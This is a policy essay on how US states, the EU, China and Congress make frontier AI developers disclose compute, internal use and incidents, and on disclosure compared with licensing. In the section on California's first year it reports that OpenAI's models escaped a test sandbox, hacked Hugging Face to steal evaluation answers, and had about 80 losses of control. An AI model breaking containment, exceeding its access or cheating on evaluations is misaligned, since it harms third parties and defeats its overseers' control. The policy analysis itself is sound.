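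The developer might have a good explanation, such as having used most of the chips to answer customers' queries. A bill records hours and chips, and the provider may not know what the customer ran on them. The check is weakest for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which would be vouching for their own models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so they are not entirely disinterested when they report on that customer.

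Know-your-customer checks let a regulator find out who is renting computing power. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that US cloud providers verify and report on foreign customers who train large AI models, but the proposal depended on Biden's order and came under the same review. BIS has since brought the idea into export control. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) said its aim was to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips remotely.

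The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very low by frontier standards. At the speed and utilisation in the worked example, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the customer checks that foreign data centres carry out. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

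This presumption gives a silent company a reason to disclose, which solves a problem that the theory of voluntary disclosure left open. But the rule covers only some foreign customers, and the records go to exporters first. BIS adds up a customer's computing power across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers would therefore apparently stay under the limit at every one. It could not easily train a single large model that way, but it could run many copies of a smaller one.

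Malaysia plans to make data centre operators disclose how much electricity they use and how many advanced chips they import, with a bill expected in 2027. The investment ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers in November, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that a colocation operator, which rents out space and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the computing power.

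Import records show that chips arrived, but not whether they stayed in the country. Malaysia's investment minister said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Electricity records could reveal that a building supposedly full of chips is drawing very little power, but they are too imprecise for counting chips. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw between 1 and 2 kilowatts, depending on the chip and the workload, a site using 100 megawatts could hold 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes the same objection and adds that Malaysia's plan lacks physical audits.

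Outside researchers can estimate a model's training compute from what its developer has published, such as the number of chips and the length of the run. BIS relied on Epoch AI's estimates in 2024 when it said that virtually no existing model exceeded 10^26 operations. These estimates are a reasonable way to spot released models that should have been reported, and the Commission can itself classify a model in response to such a tip. The estimates become less accurate as developers publish less, and they may never include internal models.

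A regulator that combined bills, customer records, chip imports and electricity use could usually tell whether a company had enough computing power for the run it reported, or for a large one it did not report. Only the developer's job logs, which record which program ran on which chips and when, can show what the chips were doing. The Defense Production Act already allows the US government to inspect a company's records and premises. A rule like the 2024 proposal could therefore in principle have included spot checks of these logs, but BIS proposed only written questions.

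## What AI safety laws make developers tell regulators, and when

The federal proposal for quarterly compute reports never took effect, so states impose most of the reporting duties on AI developers in the United States. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover frontier developers, but California and New York reserve their heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In the EU, developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the AI Act's safety duties.

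### The reports and their timing

| Report | Where | When it is due | What the developer has usually done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | New York | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after certain changes | Nothing, if it is about to train its first frontier model; everything, for models it already has |
| Model report | California, New York, EU | At or before release | Signed the contracts, trained the model and often used it internally |
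| Summary of risks from internal use | California, New York | Every quarter | Begun using the model |
| Incident report | California, New York, EU | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 2 to 15 days in the EU | Whatever led to the incident |
| Independent audit | Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Most of the above |

California and New York shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires incident reports. Its audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

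Suppose a large developer already registered in New York signs a contract for chips on 15 January 2027 and starts training on 1 March 2028. Its staff begin to rely on the model on 2 July, and it releases the model on 1 November. It owes New York no report when it signs the contract or starts training. According to National Law Review, summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the one covering July to September is due by 30 October, 120 days after staff began relying on the model and more than 21 months after the contract. The model report is due at release, two days later. Unlike the state laws, EU law requires notice within two weeks of the developer knowing that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the European Commission would probably hear first.

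Registration is the only duty under state law that can come before training. Kwon and Casper note that a large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. New York's Act counts a company as a frontier developer if it intends to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, even before it starts. But the duty applies to the company, not to each training run, so a developer that registers this December need not file again before a run ten times larger, unless the larger run counts as a material change to what it reported.

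Signing a cloud contract, taking an investment or booking a training run triggers none of the duties in the table. The closest duty is New York's requirement that a company renew its registration when a model changes owner. The state would learn of a conventional takeover, but probably not of a licence-and-hire deal, because the start-up would still own its models.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a frontier model and have no customers. Under New York's law it would not be a large developer, so it would not have to register or send quarterly summaries. If only its own staff used the model, it would not need a model report either, because both states define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. It would then have to send the state only incident reports.

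Developers must publish a model report by the time they release the model, but they can publish it at the moment of release. This matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it if the report alarms somebody. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with poor practices could in principle comply by describing them accurately. The requirement is still useful because it makes companies disclose something about risks they would rather not discuss.

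### What states hear about internal use

Of the four sets of rules Kwon and Casper compared, they consider the California and New York laws the most explicit attempts to cover internal deployment. Each quarter, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Catastrophic means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

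Under California's law, developers send their summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A developer can replace the quarterly timetable with "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In New York, a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

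The duty covers only the assessments a company has made, so a company that assesses less has less to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that developers will skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously if a law requires reports on them without setting a minimum standard. Dranove and Jin described the same problem with drug companies and side effects. Both states also make a developer publish a framework explaining how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer therefore cannot skip the work entirely, though it writes the framework itself.

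Kwon and Casper's most specific complaint is about the word "extensively". Under both laws, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines the term. It could mean how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far they rely on its output. A developer might decide that a model 40 researchers run day and night is not in extensive use because its other 4,000 employees do not use it.

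The undefined word matters less for the quarterly summary, which covers internal use of any extent, than for the review, which is the one step that should happen before staff come to depend on a model. The company does that review itself and sends the state nothing at the time.

The summaries also don't have to include the evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs that would let the state check them. The 2024 federal proposal would have gone further, since BIS planned to ask for red-team test results.

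Developers also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. In California and New York, the framework must say how the company judges that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The EU Code gives more guidance, requiring a signatory to update its report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when the model gets access to more tools or more computing power to run on. But the duty depends on whether the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds. A developer that makes many small changes can call each one immaterial. A regulator could limit this by requiring companies to compare the current system with the one they last reported, not with the previous version.

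In the EU, it is unclear whether a purely internal model needs a detailed report. Kwon and Casper find that developers owe the Code's model reports only when they place a model on the market, so for an internal model the Commission would otherwise receive only a high-level description of the company's safety processes. But they cite a recital of the AI Act under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most models that do real work inside a company would meet that description. The Commission could fairly argue from this recital that those models need full reports too, which would close much of the gap in disclosure.

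One argument for vague terms is that precise ones can cover too much. Kwon and Casper accept that research and everyday use overlap inside an AI company, and that a badly drawn line could burden ordinary experiments. For example, defining "extensive use" as more than 1,000 hours of work a month would cover a good deal of harmless testing.

### What researchers would add to the reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what a useful report would contain. It counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This definition is sensibly wider than the usual one, because a model on public sale can still damage its successor by writing bad training code for it.

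The proposed questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under capabilities, a developer would report how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and what share of its internal computing goes to running the internal models. Under usage, it would report what tasks the models do and how long they work unsupervised, from seconds to days. Under safety measures, it would describe its monitoring and say whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors. Under governance, it would say who has access and which uses it forbids.

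They would give priority to four disclosures that they think carry little burden or risk:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last would probably be the most useful to a regulator. If the proportion fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in a year, people would be losing control over how the company builds its models, and the regulator could ask about the drop. Computing share is not on the priority list, and contracts and investors are not even on the full list, so researchers who want much more disclosure about internal models still see little need to disclose the deals behind them.

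The risks of disclosure are also clearest for the computing share. A competitor could infer from a sudden change that a developer had begun a large project, and might speed up its own work in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators the details and the public a rounded summary. They suggest the same for descriptions of safeguards, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use the details to get around the safeguards. They also worry that companies will avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to report what they find, or will point to a rival's weaker practices to justify their own.

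They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. Like the state summaries, these reports would mostly describe changes that had already happened. The EU Code is slightly more forward-looking. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure that requires model reports to describe how the developer expects to use a model as well as how it has used it.

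Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator would struggle to verify any of this, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the frameworks they publish create a written record. This is only partly convincing, because the record can embarrass a company only after someone discovers what really happened.

### California's first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early allegation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the framework's high level of cybersecurity risk, and Midas read the framework as requiring protection at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. OpenAI said that Midas had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". An outside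 group could make this complaint because the framework and the model's safety report were public, unlike the quarterly summaries, which only the state sees.

A much larger test came in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual filters off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

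OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, such as injury or mass death. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

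KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the law more carefully and conclude that the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to provoke hacking, not to make the models deceive OpenAI. They think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

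New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore have made no difference, because the 72 hours begin only when a company has good reason to believe that a qualifying incident has occurred. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an event shows deception or higher risk until someone has investigated it, and that a report is supposed to start the investigation. Kwon and Casper make a similar circularity argument about internal models. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report anything that shows unexpected capabilities or a security failure, starting with a brief notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

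Even a qualifying report would contain little. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

Outsiders know almost nothing about what California has received, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, but the first summary could be nearly empty if the agency keeps to its reading of the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

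Companies have disclosed a good deal voluntarily. An Anthropic manager told the same hearing that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its own incident, but they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

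California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It makes no separate claim under SB 53, which fits the state's view that the attack was not reportable. The complaint seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If a court counted each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

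According to the complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, notified the affected organisations and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on either account.

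If the state's version is right, it is fairly strong evidence against relying on regulators' power to request information. Bonta knew which company to ask and what to ask about, and he had legal authority, but after seven weeks he still lacked answers about most of the 80 incidents. A standing duty to report every loss of control would have produced about 80 dated reports from one company, few enough for a small office to read. That duty would not have required OpenAI to report its tests in advance, so the case supports broader incident reporting more than pre-commitment disclosure.

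OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might partly want to hinder its competitors. That motive and a sincere wish for a stronger law are both plausible, and a reporting duty can be a good idea even if a large company supports it for bad reasons.

On 18 November an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents. It also recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The second recommendation comes closer to compute disclosure than anything in current state law, although it covers computing already under way rather than planned.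 Legislators return on 7 December and have not voted on any of the recommendations.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the case for light disclosure laws like SB 53. AI changes so quickly, it says, that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. The state should therefore let companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use the disclosures to write better laws.

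The argument is reasonable, but the first year mainly tested the part that relies on trusting companies. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the California or New York laws. Legislators learned about runaway agents from Hugging Face, voluntary company reports and outside researchers to whom the companies gave access, not through SB 53's reporting channel. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Supporters can also point out that SB 53 is new and that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

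States are now adding ways to verify what developers report. In September California set up a framework for independent auditors and a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York has created a centre at Binghamton University that will help review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large developers. An auditor with access to the logs and test data behind a quarterly summary could judge whether the summary is fair. Annual audits still come after most commitments, but managers who expect an audit have a reason to keep good records from the start.

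An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers in order to keep working with them. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary joint commitment and statement of principles.

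The White House added dates on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would audit against. None of the announced steps requires the companies to report contracts, computing plans or incidents to a federal agency. An auditor might learn about all of these, but would report to the company that hired it unless the new standards provide otherwise.

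Nvidia is an unusual signatory because the other signatories buy its chips and it knows roughly how many each buyer is about to receive. If the accord ever included reporting, a federal office that wanted early warning of large computing plans could get much of it from Nvidia alone.

A company can face legal trouble for breaking a voluntary promise it made publicly. California's suit rests partly on the claim that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about strict controls and constant oversight of its tests.

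## Disclosure compared with licensing

California can fine a developer that fails to send a report, but SB 53 does not let the state keep a model off the market because officials object to the report's contents. Licensing would give a regulator that power, because a company could not begin a licensed activity until the regulator approved it. The United States licenses new drugs and nuclear reactors this way, and a few members of Congress want something similar for AI.

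### From a filing to a licence

If the regulator does nothing, a company that only has to disclose its plan can go ahead, while a company that needs a licence has to keep waiting. To stop a company that has filed, the regulator must usually show that the plan is harmful or unlawful, whereas a licence applicant must show that its plan meets the standard. A company that files normally hands over facts it already has, but a licence applicant may have to find out new ones.

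Many rules fall between a bare filing and a full licence.

| Rule | If the regulator does nothing | How a plan gets stopped | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare filing | The company goes ahead at once | The regulator sues under some other law | Drug-patent settlements |
| Filing with a waiting period | The company goes ahead when the wait ends | The regulator sues, with time to prepare | Large mergers |
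| Filing with a right to object | The company goes ahead when the period ends | The regulator objects, and the company can appeal | New drugs, 1938 to 1962 |
| Licence | The company cannot start | The company fails to persuade the regulator | New drugs since 1962, nuclear reactors |

The default for unreviewed runs matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers plan 40 large training runs a year, 2 of them dangerous, and staff can review only 30, all accurately. With a right to object, the other 10 go ahead unreviewed, including on average one dangerous run every two years. With a licence, those 10 wait, although on average 9.5 of them are harmless. The licence is then better only if a dangerous run does more than 19 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one (9.5 ÷ 0.5). That condition is easy to meet if "dangerous" means many deaths, but hard to meet if it means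 a model slightly below standard.

Making a disclosure rule more like a licence doesn't guarantee that regulators will learn anything new. US companies have long had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and the agency can object, but the law did not generally require them to test the chemical first. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of the notices included any health or safety test data. A company that ran no tests had nothing alarming to report, so it had the incentive not to test that Dranove and Jin described.

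### Drug trials

American drug law began with a system between disclosure and licensing. After a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time Merrell withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

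Kelsey's persistence is a good argument for a right to object, but the rule covered only sales. Merrell had meanwhile supplied thalidomide as an experimental drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to thousands of patients.

Congress switched to licensing in 1962. A company now needs the FDA's approval before it sells a drug, and must prove that the drug is safe and, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that it works. The company must also send the FDA its trial plan before it first gives the drug to people, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. So this licensing system includes a pre-commitment disclosure rule with a right to object.

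The 1962 law led companies to produce information they otherwise had little reason to pay for. A trial of a drug that already sells well is expensive and may show that the drug is useless, so a company might never run it. Once approval depends on the trial, the company can't sell the drug without running it. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg has argued that producing credible information about drugs is an important function of the FDA, beyond keeping bad products off the market. In Grossman's terms, the law makes the regulator assume the worst about a drug until the company proves otherwise.

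The FDA then reviewed the drugs that had gone on sale under the old filing rule. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, after doctors had prescribed them for decades. Some may have worked, since the verdict could mean only that nobody had run a good trial, but the filing rule had let them go on sale without one. Licensing is slow, however. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts a drug's typical path through the regulatory system at seven to eight years.

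### Reactors

A company must get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds the safety-related parts of a reactor. Its application must analyse how the reactor would behave at its site if, for example, a main cooling pipe broke. It must also show that the company can pay for construction, so the NRC sees some of the company's finances too. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008 and got its licence in 2012. The operator then had to pass a list of inspections and tests before loading fuel, and the NRC cleared the first reactor for fuel loading in August 2022.

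The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once issued construction and operating licences separately, so a company could finish a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. A licence for releasing an AI model would have the same weakness, since the developer would already have signed the contracts and paid for the training.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at each plant, where they can see what workers actually do, not just what the company's application says it intends to do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would similarly put independent examiners inside AI companies. Government agencies would first sort models into hazard levels with required safeguards, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities. By reading job logs and watching tests, examiners could check much of what quarterly summaries leave unverified. They would still need some event, such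 as a planned training run, to signal when to start.

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. A developer that refused to take part, or to hand over requested material such as model weights, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The requirement differs from a licence because release depends only on taking part, and nothing in the bill lets the department refuse a model that does badly in the tests.

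This makes it a strong disclosure rule with the kind of penalty a licence carries, and the tests would produce new information. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that prediction, since the department would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days, including licensing requirements and automated monitoring of hardware and cloud use. The bill also covers developers as soon as they take steps to start a training run, so officials who knew about a planned run could in principle ask about it before it began.

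The leading rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce Department would license private verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one to assess them continuously. The models themselves would not need licenses. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined at about the same level of harm as in the state laws. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only after a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

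Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed on 16 October, sets a similar harm threshold but requires a court order to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review developers regularly and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to seek the order from a federal judge in Washington, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

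The draft would also take away some power the government already has. Access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of export control restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. No licensing law was involved. Under the draft, Commerce would apparently have needed a judge to suspend the models, and no other agency could have suspended them.

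Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closest to a true licence. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI running on it, but not both, which would force Google to break itself up.

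None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since. Anthropic's text was still a private draft when Baker Botts wrote about it on 5 November. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, but no bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). Politico reported that she may proceed without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

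The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 under Democratic control, and unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could be included in final legislation.

### China's filing

China has a filing requirement that works much like a licence. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Companies wait for officials to accept the filing before launching, so a service stays off the market if the regulator does nothing.

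The filing also produces information. Under a technical document that guided these assessments from 2024, developers had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered about 300 services, so approval before launch has not stopped the industry from releasing products.

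It is weaker evidence that such a system would make AI safer. Much of the testing concerns political and other unacceptable content, which officials can define and count. A model could pass and still be good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt companies that do not offer the service to the public in China.

| Proposal or rule | Can a company release a model if officials do nothing? | What stops it? | Does it reach internal use? |
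|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, if it takes part in testing | Refusing to take part | Partly: the duty to hand over material does, the release ban doesn't |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | An order from the Commerce Secretary | Yes |
| Anthropic's October draft | Yes | A judge's order | Apparently |
| National AI Charter Act | No | Lack of a charter or required testing | Unclear |
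| China's filing | No, for services to the public | Officials not accepting the filing | No |

### Licensing without a standard

The best argument for stopping at disclosure is that nobody yet knows what a licence should require. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Bommasani and colleagues also noted that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science, and they recommended policies that generate evidence.

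When neither side can prove much, the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. An honest regulator may have to refuse every model if developers must show that a model is safe, and the government may never block a model if it must show that a catastrophe is imminent. Baker Botts points out that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, though several have been alarming.

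Drug law is a partial precedent for imposing a requirement before its detailed standard exists. Congress required well-controlled studies in 1962, but the FDA did not define these in regulations until 1970. The definition came partly because the requirement gave companies a reason to argue about it. But researchers had been running controlled drug trials since the 1940s, and there is no equally trusted test for whether a model will escape its developer's control. For now, a regulator could license a developer's process by checking that it has run specified tests and secured its weights, without certifying that the model is safe.

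The other reply is that disclosure only informs regulators unless they also have the power to stop what is disclosed, as the FTC found with drug-patent settlements before 2013. By June 2026 Amodei had adopted a version of this view, writing that the risks had arrived, that disclosure was no longer enough, and that government should be able to block a model that fails to meet high safety standards, as it can with aircraft.

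Information sometimes leads to action under another law, as the June suspension shows. But an agency without its own authority to act will use whichever law fits, and export controls were not written for judging whether a model is safe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials push companies to fix weaknesses early, before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be a sensible middle position, because a regulator that learned of weak safeguards from a report could order specific repairs without deciding whether the whole model was safe.

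### Entry, delay and capture

A licence takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an outside assessment cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 40 percent for one earning $50 million. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring continuous assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a start-up with billions to spend and no revenue would be exempt even from the annual audit, although the emergency orders would still apply to it.

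Jayapal's charter would set a higher barrier, because any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. Saxena reported in September that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee but none had reached the floor. If established companies got their charters first, they could keep the market to themselves while new companies waited years.

Delay is easier to defend for AI models than for chip contracts, because a pause gives researchers time to test. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A leading developer can evidently tolerate a pause of that length, although waiting is easier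 for a company that chooses when to pause than for one that has to queue for a license.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a risk under any of these rules, but it matters more when the regulator's approval is worth billions. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though there were inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown largely to spare its owner the cost.

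Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient if they wanted to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act would at least require Congress's auditors to report each year on the verifiers' independence. A filing rule gives officials less opportunity for corruption than licensing does, because companies don't need their approval.

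Licensing also gives politicians leverage. A government on bad terms with a developer could leave its application undecided without giving a reason, whereas under a filing rule it would have to act openly and defend itself in court. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism, and his company has reason to want them, having lost its Pentagon business in February and access to its best models in June.

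### Models that never go on sale

A release licence does not cover internal use, much as the 1938 drug law did not cover Merrell's experimental tablets. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would have no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside the company. This is slightly overstated, because the daily fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part or hand over material. The practical problem, which they describe elsewhere, is that officials would not know whom to fine.

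The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face that came just before the bill.

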